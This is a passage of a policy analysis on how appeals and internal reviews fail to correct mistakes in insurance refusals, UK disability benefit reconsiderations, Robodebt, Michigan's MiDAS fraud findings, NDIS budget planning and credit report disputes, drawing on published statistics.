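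Insurers may have rejected more good appeals, patients may have sent better evidence, or the outside reviewers may have become more generous. Bruch and colleagues write that the figures "signal that upstream oversight may not be functioning as intended".

An earlier study in Health Affairs found that outside reviewers in California, New York, Oregon and Washington reversed 46% of the refusals they reviewed from 2019 to 2023, according to Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. The study offers little independent confirmation, because 33,259 of its 51,236 cases came from New York.

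### What those reversals say about the internal appeal

In nearly all of the roughly 24,000 New York cases that ended in a reversal, someone at the insurer had already reconsidered the refusal and upheld it. If the outside reviewer was right and had the same evidence, the internal appeal failed to correct a mistake. Bruch and colleagues assumed that the outside reviewers were right, though Bruch told Clark that the reviewers may have had more information than the insurer. His co-author Ayesha Rahim said the types of cases that reach outside review could also explain the rates, and that the researchers could not separate these explanations without a comparison group.

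The state could find out how much new evidence matters by having the three review companies record, for each reversal, whether the decisive document was already in the insurer's file. If it usually was, internal reviewers either missed it or judged it differently.

Very few refusals go to an outside reviewer. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* has national figures for the Affordable Care Act Marketplace, and they can be combined with New York's reversal rate to give a rough idea of the scale. Of 100,000 refused claims:

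- patients appeal fewer than 1,000
- insurers uphold about 660 of those refusals
- about 26 go to external review
- outside reviewers reverse about 12

Only 5% of Marketplace refusals are for medical necessity, so many of the 100,000 would have given a medical reviewer nothing to decide. Still, of the people who lose an internal appeal, about 634 stop there and 26 go further. New York's reversals are good evidence that internal appeals leave some mistakes uncorrected, but they cannot show how many of those 634 people should have won.

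### Laws that require a clinician

Seven states responded to automated refusals in 2026 by passing laws that require a licensed clinician to make any adverse decision about medical necessity, according to Physicians Practice's *8 ways to fight back when a payer's algorithm denies your claim* (2026). An insurer that upholds a refusal on appeal is arguably making another adverse decision, so these laws could also cover appeals, depending on how each state defines the term. That would go further than the federal rule, which only requires the plan to consult a clinician. But state insurance laws generally do not bind employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

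Cigna's case also shows that such a requirement may achieve little, since doctors signed the PxDx refusals. The plaintiffs say California law already required licensed physicians to decide whether care was necessary. Maryland's law goes further and requires an insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible in evaluating each case. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying.

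A state could make its requirement easier to enforce by specifying what the clinician must read before refusing, both the first time and on appeal. An insurer's computer logs can show whether a doctor opened the patient's record, but it is much harder to prove whether she used her own judgement.

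## Disability benefit reconsideration in the United Kingdom

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a UK benefit that helps with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. People, rather than software, decide who gets it. Its records are still unusually useful for studying how decisions are reviewed, because claimants must ask for a reconsideration before they can go to a tribunal, and the government publishes results for both stages. About 4 million people in England and Wales were entitled to PIP in April 2026, according to *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a statistical release from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit.

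### From the assessment report to the tribunal

A claimant first fills in a form about how her condition affects everyday activities such as cooking, washing and getting about. A health professional from a DWP contractor then assesses her and writes a report recommending a score for each activity. A DWP case manager reads the report, the form and any medical evidence, and makes the first decision. A claimant who scores eight points for daily living gets £76.70 a week, and one who scores twelve gets £114.60, with separate payments for mobility. DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) describes this process and reports on interviews with 37 claimants.

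The assessor's recommended score gives the case manager a pre-filled answer, as an automated decision would, although a person wrote it. Suppose the assessor writes that a claimant can cook a simple meal, when she can do so only on a good day. The case manager has never met her and may well accept the score.

A claimant who disagrees with the decision normally has a month to ask for a mandatory reconsideration, DWP's internal review. Latimer, Shah and colleagues (2021) explain in *The cost of not getting Personal Independence Payment decisions right first time* that another team in the department reviews the case. The official reviewing it reads the same assessment report as the first decision-maker, along with anything new the claimant has sent, and may contact the claimant. Some of the claimants DWP interviewed had expected another assessment. Others had wrongly believed that the department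 would ask their GP for evidence during the first assessment, so the file may lack medical records that the claimant assumes are there.

If the award stays the same, she can appeal to an independent tribunal. The two officials may repeat the assessor's mistake because they rely on the same report, but the tribunal can find it by asking her in person how often she cooks and what happens when she tries.

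Before 2013, a claimant needed to make only one request, an appeal, which went to DWP first. An official would normally look at the decision again. If the official did not change it in the claimant's favour, the case went to the tribunal automatically, much as upheld refusals now do in Medicare Advantage. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE with the Administrative Justice Council (AJC), gives the government's reasons for making reconsideration a separate stage, including settling disputes early, sparing the tribunals unnecessary work and encouraging claimants to send more evidence. But a claimant who loses at reconsideration now has to fill in an appeal form and explain her reasons a second time.

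### The 80% measure

Reconsideration changed few decisions in its early years. The reversal rate for Personal Independence Payment (PIP) stayed between the high teens and low twenties until mid-2018, according to JUSTICE. The rate for Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work, rarely rose above 15% between 2015 and 2017.

In May 2017 the Department for Work and Pensions answered a freedom of information request about how it measured the performance of reconsideration. A post on Rightsnet, a forum for benefits advisers, reproduces the answer. One of the department's two key measures was that "80% of the original decisions are to be upheld". In the year to March 2017, officials upheld 87.5%.

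The retired judge Sir Henry Brooke called the Department for Work and Pensions' 80% reconsideration target an outrageous interference with the rule of law. Brooke (2017), in *mandatory reconsiderations and the rule of law*, assumed that managers used it to judge civil servants and decide on promotions. Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee was also worried. According to a statement in Disability Rights UK's *DWP abandons 80% benefit reconsideration targets*, the committee had heard that officials were under "pressure to turn out numbers" and that reconsiderations simply "rubber stamp" the original decision.

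The department denied that it had a target. In September 2017 it told MPs that it did not give the 80% measure to the officials who made or reconsidered initial decisions, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2017). In an answer that December, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2017), the minister Sarah Newton said the figure only helped to identify areas where initial decisions might be poor. She also promised that the department would check quality in other ways, because the figure had caused anxiety and confusion.

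Newton's explanation is plausible, because a manager has good reason to look into an office if reviewers reverse 40% of its decisions. The published wording reads like a target, but officials were already upholding more than 80% of decisions, so a target of 80% would not have required them to uphold more. None of these documents shows that an official rejected a good case to meet such a target.

The measure was still a poor test of initial decisions, because if officials had rubber-stamped them all, they would have upheld 100% and the measure would have shown no problem.

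### What changed in 2019

In 2019 DWP began contacting claimants during reconsideration, when officials thought it appropriate, to collect more evidence by phone or in writing. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose quickly. The table combines figures from DWP and JUSTICE for PIP reconsiderations of all kinds.

| Period | Reconsiderations that changed the award |
|---|---|
| Until mid-2018 | high teens to low twenties |
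| January 2019 | 23% |
| December 2019 | 39% |
| April 2020 | 57% |
| From May 2020 | about 37% to 39% |
| January 2021 | 52% |
| February to April 2026 | 26% |

Under the new approach, the second official could phone the claimant as well as reread the assessor's report. The official might learn that the claimant cooks only on good days, or that she has a hospital letter she never thought to send. JUSTICE concluded that reconsideration was no longer the "rubber stamping exercise" it had been, at least for PIP and ESA.

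The timing suggests that the phone calls helped. The ESA reversal rate also rose during 2019, from 23% to 51%, which suggests that the increases for the two benefits had a common cause. But DWP did not introduce the calls as a controlled trial, so other changes that year may have contributed. Its statistics also do not break down reversal rates by whether officials contacted the claimant.

The later peaks had other causes. DWP attributes the one in April 2020 to disruption from the COVID-19 pandemic. Another, in July 2021, came after DWP changed the time allowed for returning the claim form and automatically refused people who missed the deadline. Many of them asked for a reconsideration, and the reversal rate jumped. An official can reverse such a refusal without disputing any judgment about how disabled the claimant is.

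The rate then fell, and since about May 2022 it has stayed near its present level, which DWP describes as similar to that of mid-2018. The gain of 2019 has largely disappeared. DWP still says that officials may contact claimants, but it does not say how often they do. The rate may have fallen because officials make fewer calls, because initial decisions have improved and contain fewer mistakes, or because the mix of cases has changed.

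The share of reconsiderations that change an award varies widely with the type of decision disputed. Over the five years to April 2026, DWP completed 1.4 million reconsiderations, excluding those that claimants withdrew, and changed the award in 28% of them, or about 390,000. Roughly a million followed an assessment, and DWP changed the award in only about 200,000 of these. It must therefore have changed the award in nearly half of the other 400,000 or so, which include disputes over unreturned forms. This is a rough estimate, since the two sets of figures cover slightly different months.

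The overall rate overstates how often a second official disagrees with an assessor. When claimants dispute an initial decision that followed an assessment, officials change the award in only 16% of cases. The figure was 11% for initial decisions made in the last three months of 2024 and 16% a year later, though DWP may revise both as it completes more cases.

### What happens at the tribunal

DWP also tracks what happens at reconsideration and appeal to decisions made after an assessment. The table covers decisions made from January 2021 to December 2025 and what had happened to them by March 2026. In an award review, DWP decides whether someone who already receives PIP should keep it, and at what level.

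| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Reconsiderations requested | 710,000 | 300,000 |
| Reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Reconsiderations followed by an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals that DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Decisions reversed at a hearing | 65% | 80% |

Comparing 16% with 65% may make reconsideration look worse than it is, because people who go on to a tribunal are likely to have stronger cases than those who stop. Counting changed decisions avoids part of this problem. Latimer and colleagues report that in the seven years to March 2020, reconsideration changed 158,000 awards after an initial assessment and tribunals changed 181,000. DWP conceded roughly another 47,000 appeals, according to JUSTICE's figures, which cover six more months. If all these changes corrected mistakes,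 reconsideration corrected about 158,000 of 386,000, or 41%. The true share was probably lower, because some people with wrong decisions never appealed.

The department argues in its defence that tribunals often hear new evidence, particularly from the claimant in person. This is a fair defence of an official whose file records that a claimant can cook and contains nothing to contradict it. Months later, the tribunal can learn by asking her a few questions that she burns herself or needs her daughter to lift the pans.

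It is a weaker defence of the process as a whole. The original assessment was supposed to find out how her condition affected her daily life, so she may only be telling the tribunal what the assessor should have asked about. Since 2019, officials have also been able to phone claimants and ask.

Tribunals did not reverse fewer of the remaining decisions, which suggests that missing evidence was not the main problem or that the phone calls had not solved it. Latimer and colleagues put the success rate for PIP appeals in 2019/20 at 76%. It was 75% for PIP and ESA appeals in 2020/21, and JUSTICE and AJC concluded that reconsideration was still missing many inaccurate awards. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness from the disability charity Sense told MPs that the department was now gathering more evidence, yet tribunals were overturning 76% of the PIP and ESA cases they heard, all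 of which had been through reconsideration.

The calls may have been too short or too rare to replace a hearing. Or they may have settled many of the strongest cases, while people with weak ones became less likely to appeal. That would keep the tribunal's reversal rate high even if reconsideration had improved.

DWP concedes some appeals before a hearing, so these are harder to explain by what claimants say there. In disputes over award reviews, the department concedes 45% of appeals, although one of its officials has already reconsidered the decision and either upheld it or changed it less than the claimant wanted. The claimant may have sent a new medical letter with the appeal form. Otherwise, someone in the department has read much the same file and reached a different decision, which suggests that the official who reconsidered the case could have reached it too.

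Concessions fell from 37% of appeals against initial decisions in 2020/21 to 17% in 2024/25. This may be because reconsideration now catches more of the obvious mistakes, which would be an improvement, or because the department has become less willing to concede.

### Claimants who stop after reconsideration

Between April 2013 and September 2020, reconsideration left 780,000 Personal Independence Payment (PIP) awards unchanged. JUSTICE found that 360,000 of those claimants, or 46%, lodged an appeal. Claimants won 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) conceded 13% of all appeals before a hearing.

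The 46% appeal rate is high compared with other systems. In the US insurance Marketplace, only about 4% of people who lose an internal appeal go on to external review. Tribunal results are therefore much better evidence about PIP reconsiderations in general than New York's external reviews are about insurers' internal appeals. Tribunals reversed or DWP conceded a total of about 228,000 decisions, so at least 29% of the 780,000 unchanged awards were probably wrong.

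That leaves 420,000 people who did not appeal. JUSTICE infers from the high success rate at tribunals that some of them also had wrong decisions. This is very likely true, although the 67% success rate may overstate the share of wrong decisions among people who chose not to appeal. If only one in five had a wrong decision, that would still be 84,000 people.

Claimants often give reasons for stopping that have little to do with the strength of their case. According to JUSTICE and AJC, many see no point in continuing after two refusals, and some apply for other benefits instead. Confusion and fatigue are a particular problem for people with mental health conditions or learning disabilities. Psychiatric disorders are the main condition in 39% of PIP claims, so the people who find it hardest to appeal may be a large share of those the benefit is meant to help.

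Some of the claimants DWP interviewed had not asked for a reconsideration. Some of them were satisfied with their award. Others were emotionally exhausted or believed that the department would not change its mind, and a few could not remember reading that they could challenge the decision. With only 37 interviews, the research cannot show how common each reason is.

Around 2020, a claimant who went all the way to a tribunal waited an average of 55 weeks for a final answer: 17 for the initial decision, seven for the reconsideration and 31 for the appeal. Latimer and colleagues describe a 65-year-old man with diabetes, asthma, arthritis and depression whose PIP stopped after a reassessment gave him no points, although his health had got worse since his last award. Losing PIP made his family subject to a cap on their total benefits, which cut their housing benefit to 50p a week. He fell more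 than £4,000 behind with the rent, and his landlord threatened to evict the family. He eventually won his appeal.

Getting the answer right sooner would also save DWP some administrative costs. Latimer and colleagues estimate that each reconsideration costs the department £66 to £92 and each appeal £285 to £399. Spending an extra £30 on every reconsideration would pay for itself if it prevented about one appeal for every ten reconsiderations. But these sums are small beside the standard daily living payment of nearly £4,000 a year. A wrong refusal that nobody appeals saves the government far more than an early correction would. There is no evidence that officials decide cases with this in mind, but cost alone gives the department little reason to look for mistakes that claimants have stopped disputing.

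### Faster reviews and fewer of them

Since October 2025, DWP has completed more PIP reconsiderations than it has received. It links this to having more decision-making staff, according to UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). By April 2026 the median wait for people disputing new claims was 43 days, 36 days shorter than three months earlier. The reversal rate for initial decisions following an assessment rose over roughly the same period, so there is no sign that officials reduced the backlog by upholding refusals more readily. In October 2026 the department still had 71,000 PIP reconsiderations waiting, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

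Demand for reconsiderations may keep growing. Claimants asked for 74,000 between February and April 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Over the same year, the proportion of assessed new claims that led to an award fell from 50% to 44%. If DWP has become stricter without becoming more accurate, more of the people asking for reconsideration will have been wrongly refused.

A government-commissioned review of PIP, led by the minister Sir Stephen Timms, concluded in November 2026 that the system was no longer fit for purpose. The government immediately promised to cut unnecessary award reviews for people whose conditions are unlikely to improve, according to DWP's *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Tribunals reverse 80% of the award review decisions they hear, so fewer reviews could spare many people a wrong decision even if reconsideration does not change. The government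 plans to respond to the wider recommendations in the coming weeks and publish a White Paper in the new year.

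## Automated benefit debts in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment system each repeated the same mistake across many thousands of people because the rule in the software was wrong, whereas a British tribunal that reverses a disability decision is usually correcting a mistake about one person. Both systems used fixed rules rather than modern AI. Many people who appealed won, but their wins did little for those who hadn't appealed. Michigan later rechecked the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, which directly measured how often unappealed decisions were wrong. The records of Medicare Advantage and the UK's disability benefits lack that measure.

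### How averaging creates a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) began Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits.

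Suppose a café worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000 for the year. In the other 13 fortnights she has no work, so she claims a benefit and correctly reports no income. For simplicity, assume the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| For each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
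| Benefit due | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Averaging produces a debt of $5,850 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. The error comes from assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight. The tax office's figure for her annual income is correct, and the software divided it correctly. Assuming equal earnings does no harm to someone with steady pay, but people who move on and off benefits often have irregular work.

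If she asks for a review and the reviewer repeats the calculation, even a careful check will produce the same debt, because $26,000 divided by 26 is still $1,000. The result can change only if she supplies payslips showing when she earned the money, or if the reviewer decides that an average does not prove a debt.

Government staff had used tax data to look for mismatches before Robodebt, and averaging was not new either, as BTW Media points out. Under Robodebt, the checks ran on a larger scale and recipients were expected to enter their old pay details online themselves. Payslips from several years earlier are hard to find, particularly for someone who has had a string of casual jobs. Some recipients could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice,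 requiring urgent reform*. The scheme was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers on their files often lapsed.

A gap between averaged and reported income can be a good reason to ask someone about her earnings. But the Royal Commission's report, in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, calls the idea that averaging "without more could prove a debt" unsound. Officials also charged penalties, on what the report calls the "extraordinary assumption" that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income, although the café worker had reported everything.

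### Tribunal rulings that changed one case at a time

People who lost an internal review could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), an independent body with two tiers. The minister Bill Shorten told Parliament that from 2016 the AAT made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Terry Carney, who sat on the first tier, made several of these decisions in 2017.

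The department could have appealed Carney's decisions to the second tier or stopped averaging, but it did neither. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An appeal would have made the cases public. By accepting each loss, the government kept the rulings out of public view, and the Commission found that this shielded the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, from bad publicity. The person who had gone to the tribunal won her case, but the software kept sending the same debt notices to other people.

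Evidence to the Royal Commission suggests that the staff who handled appeals did not pass on what the tribunal was finding either. The New Daily (2023) reported that Ms Bundy, who had managed the appeals branch, admitted she had not read a key ruling on the scheme or 2014 legal advice that averaging would be unlawful. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year. The branch had other work, and one manager could not have read every decision, but if staff had recorded why the department lost each case, averaging should soon have stood out.

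Even a careful internal reviewer would keep confirming debts based on averaged income as long as the department told staff that averaging was acceptable. The tribunal could see the error, but it could not make the department apply its reasoning to later cases.

The scheme lasted until 2019, when the Federal Court found it unlawful. It had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the court did. It accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Several are meant to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, another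 is that agencies should publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. An expert could have found the problem with Robodebt by reading its rule, without examining individual cases.

### Michigan's recheck of fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began operating in 2013. It decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Until August 2015, it could find someone guilty of fraud and set the penalty without human involvement. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17 (2016). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports, based on records that the Detroit Free Press obtained, that the software often lacked information it needed because of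 a fault in importing data.

Appeal results were an early warning of problems with Michigan's system. A state audit in February 2016 found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A second audit that April found that the Unemployment Insurance Agency, which ran the system, had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

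The agency then began to recheck old findings. Its first results, in late 2016, produced the widely quoted error rate of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency had found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017), but these were only part of the total. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published that August, gives the complete figures and covers 62,784 findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed.

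| Original finding | Cases rechecked | Fraud finding reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The best figure for fully automated findings is therefore 85%, not 93%. If the final count includes the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the automated findings it rechecked later, so the first batch was not typical. Comparing 93% with 44%, as people sometimes do, exaggerates the difference that investigators made, because the 93% is a partial result and the 44% is a complete one.

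The 85% is an error rate for accusations of fraud, which requires intent. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. A reversal therefore did not necessarily mean that the person owed nothing, whereas the café worker's debt did not exist.

The agency was also checking its own work, after criticism from Congress and during a federal lawsuit, which it settled in February 2017. It might have conceded some sound findings to end the controversy or confirmed some unsound ones. But it tried to contact people, considered documents that had arrived late, and stopped using a rule that the US Department of Labor had disallowed, rather than simply rerunning the software. That rule greatly affected what the investigators could add.

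### What the investigators added

The investigators' error rate of 44% is about half the rate for software alone, but some of that difference may come from the cases rather than the investigators. The program sent some cases to an investigator and decided the others itself. If it sent those with stronger evidence, the findings would have held up better whoever made them. If it sent the hardest ones, the comparison understates how much the investigators helped. To measure their effect, the agency would have had to send cases to investigators at random.

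By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was about halfway through rechecking the fraud cases that had some staff involvement. It had examined 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
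| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There was no overpayment | 5% |
| A hearing office had sent the case back | 0.5% |

The first reason is the same averaging error as Robodebt's, but over a shorter period. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims unemployment benefit for the other eight. Her employer reports wages of $6,500 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

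Averaging accounts for about 34 of the 47.5 percentage points. Without it, and with everything else unchanged, the reversal rate for these cases would have been about 13%. An investigator could notice a missing document or a claimant's good explanation. But if she accepted a quarterly average as evidence of weekly work, she would repeat the program's mistake on every case of this type.

Some of these people may have worked while claiming benefits. The agency reversed a finding based on averaging unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, and employers often didn't, so a reversal didn't prove innocence. Still, the agency had no adequate evidence for the accusations, and its investigators had let them stand.

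The second reason, which is encouraging for human review, is that in about 1,000 cases staff reached a claimant and learned something the agency had not known. The investigators could have asked the same questions the first time.

### Why individual appeals are slow to correct a shared error

Appeals resolved 4,955 of the Michigan fraud cases from this period. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings, and the recheck would have corrected the rest. At 13,000 decisions a year, Australia's tribunal would need about 29 years to decide the cases of 381,000 people, even if it heard only Robodebt cases.

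This need not matter if an agency learns from the appeals it loses. It could use one convincing ruling against averaging to correct every averaged debt. But an appeal normally decides only one person's case, and nobody has to check who else the reasoning applies to.

Appeals also don't reliably show how common an error is, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, gives the example of immigration courts, where detention changes how likely someone is to appeal, regardless of how flawed the order is. In Michigan, judging by the appeals, 92% of fraud findings were wrong, while the recheck of unappealed findings put the figure at 70%. The appeals correctly indicated a serious problem but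 overstated its extent, unless the recheck missed many errors.

Ho and colleagues recommend that agencies run quality assurance programmes, which examine decisions to find the causes of errors and ways to prevent them. They argue that constitutional due process should be judged by the accuracy of the whole system as well as by the rights each person can use. The Administrative Conference recommended statistical quality reporting for benefit decisions as early as 1973, but Ho and colleagues write that in practice agencies measure speed much better than accuracy.

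A small random sample of unappealed decisions can show whether errors are common. If Michigan had drawn 100 of its fully automated findings at random in 2014 and investigated them properly, it would probably have found between 78 and 92 wrong. Even if only one finding in ten had been wrong, a sample of 50 would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one wrong finding. The agency could have stopped the program after a few weeks of work by a small team, instead of spending much of 2016 and 2017 rechecking more than 60,000 cases.

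The people checking the sample have to be able to recognise the error. The US Social Security Administration defines a good decision as "factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record, and policy compliant." A Robodebt notice would have passed a check that asked only whether staff had followed policy, because averaging was the policy. A check for factual accuracy would have caught the error only if the checker had asked an employer or a bank when the money was paid. Without that information, the check would have measured only how consistently the department applied averaging.

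When a sample reveals a shared error, an agency can recheck each case or reverse the whole class at once. The choice depends partly on how many decisions are wrong. If Michigan had cancelled every fully automated fraud finding in August 2015, it would have cleared about 34,200 people's cases up to two years earlier, but it would also have dropped about 6,000 findings that it later confirmed. Cancelling the findings in the investigators' cases would have corrected 9,900 wrong ones but dropped about 12,600 confirmed ones, which is much harder to defend.

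The class is often better defined by the error than by who made the decision. Michigan eventually did roughly this, cancelling findings based on quarterly averages unless an employer supplied weekly wages. Australia could have done the same with debts based on averaging alone. This approach puts the work of finding evidence back on the organisation making the accusation, and it helps people who never opened the letter.

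Refunds don't fully make up for the harm of waiting. Michigan said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, for accusations dating back as far as 2013. In Australia, several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts, according to The New Daily.

### Australia's new disability plans

Australia is preparing another system that uses fixed rules to calculate a sum of money from information about a person. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, will start moving adults to a new kind of plan in April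 2027. The government had intended to begin in mid-2026 but delayed the change for more testing and consultation.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, describes the steps:

1. An assessor employed by the NDIA interviews the participant about 12 areas of life, such as mobility and self-care, and about her circumstances at home. Some needs, such as a wheelchair, may call for a further assessment.
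2. The assessor writes a report listing how much support she needs and of what type.
3. Budget rules convert the report into money, using quotes, set funding levels or estimated hours of help, depending on the support.
4. Another NDIA employee, called a delegate, reviews the budget and approves the plan.

Parliament passed a law on 19 August 2026 that permits automated administrative decision-making in the scheme. The Governor-General signed it the next day, and the provisions took effect about a week later. But in the consultation paper, a person still conducts the assessment and another approves the plan. If software calculates the budget, the delegate who approves the plan will see a pre-filled answer, and the value of her review will depend largely on whether she is expected to do more than check that the form is complete. According to the department's *NDIS Rules* (2026), people who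 responded to an earlier consultation asked how the agency would use algorithms and how an assessment would lead to a budget. The department promised further details of the calculations later in the year.

Accounts conflict on what a tribunal will be able to do. According to Guardian Australia, NDIA managers told staff at a briefing that the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART), which has replaced the AAT, would no longer be able to alter a plan or restore funding. It could only send the plan back to the agency for another assessment. On that account, a participant who won her appeal would go through the same process she had complained about.

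The department's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), a January fact sheet, gives the tribunal a larger role. It says the tribunal "stands in the shoes of the original decision maker" and has the same powers as the delegate. Since the delegate approves the total budget, this implies that the tribunal can approve a different one, though the fact sheet does not say so explicitly. Participants must ask the agency for an internal review before going to the tribunal. Both the internal reviewer and the tribunal can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the budget rules correctly. Both can also arrange a replacement assessment.

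The official version is clearly better for participants, but it still limits how independent the outside review can be. The consultation paper defines an assessor as an NDIA employee, even for replacement assessments, so the tribunal may have to rely on the agency it is reviewing for a new assessment of a participant's needs. The new assessment may also reduce the participant's support, which could put people off asking for one.

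Suppose a woman with a fluctuating illness needs 20 hours of help a week, but the assessor meets her on a good day and records 10. Several people raised this worry in the consultation. A second assessor who asks the same questions on another good day will record 10 again, while a tribunal that hears from her and her doctor may see why both assessors were wrong. Now suppose the assessor correctly records 20 hours, but the budget rules allow too little money for each hour. The tribunal must apply the same rules, so it will reach the same inadequate figure as the delegate, for her and for everyone else with that need, until the rules are changed.

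It is best to look for such mistakes before the system starts. The NDIA is running mock assessments with participants to see whether the resulting budgets suit their needs. If it compares those budgets with ones set by experts who have not seen the calculated figures, it may find errors that thousands of separate appeals could not correct. It could then repeat the comparison each year on a random sample of unchallenged plans.

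The August law also changes how the agency recovers debts, and the influence of Robodebt is easier to see here. The NDIA must tell a participant that she has a debt and why, give her 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover it. Someone who has not kept a record in the required format can offer other evidence that she received the service, according to the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). Participants have to keep records for three years, which is easier than finding payslips from 2010. But they still bear the burden of proof. The NDIA warns in *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026) that they may have to repay money if they cannot show that they used it correctly.

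## Disputed credit reports in the United States

For nearly a year, Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, could not get a $240,000 student loan removed from her credit report, despite good evidence that it was not hers. The loan belonged to her ex-husband, and its account manager confirmed that she did not owe it, according to ProPublica (2026). She disputed it twice with Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three national credit bureaus, and then complained through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt.

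Credit bureaus collect records of people's borrowing and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. An error on Sheppard's credit report lowered her score by about 85 points, and she said she could no longer qualify to buy a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father. The dispute system that failed her runs mainly on forms, codes and fixed rules, not modern AI.

### How a letter becomes a three-digit code

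The CFPB is suing Experian over its handling of disputes, and the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) describes the usual steps:

1. A consumer tells the credit bureau that an entry is wrong, often enclosing a bank statement or a settlement agreement.
2. If the documents are conclusive, an employee can correct the entry. Experian resolves only a minority of disputes this way.
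3. Otherwise, the credit bureau fills in a one-page form with a three-digit code for the type of dispute and sometimes a short description. It sends the form to the lender through a web platform called e-OSCAR, and is supposed to attach any relevant documents.
4. The lender reviews the form and returns it with a two-digit code, which means either that the entry is accurate or that the credit bureau should change or delete it.
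5. The credit bureau follows the lender's answer and writes to the consumer.

This form is typically the only communication between the two companies during a dispute. Experian alone processes more than a million disputes a month.

The code can leave out the point of the dispute. Suppose a man owed $5,000 on a credit card and the lender accepted $3,000 to settle the debt, but his report still shows $2,000 owing. According to the CFPB, Experian's website has no option for a settled account and tells him to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then converts his choice to code 106, a general dispute about the account's status or history. Experian uses the code for settlements, 010, only for disputes that arrive by phone or post. A lender that receives code 106 may never look for the settlement. Consumer advocates have objected to these codes for years, including the National Consumer Law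 Center in *Automated Injustice* (2009).

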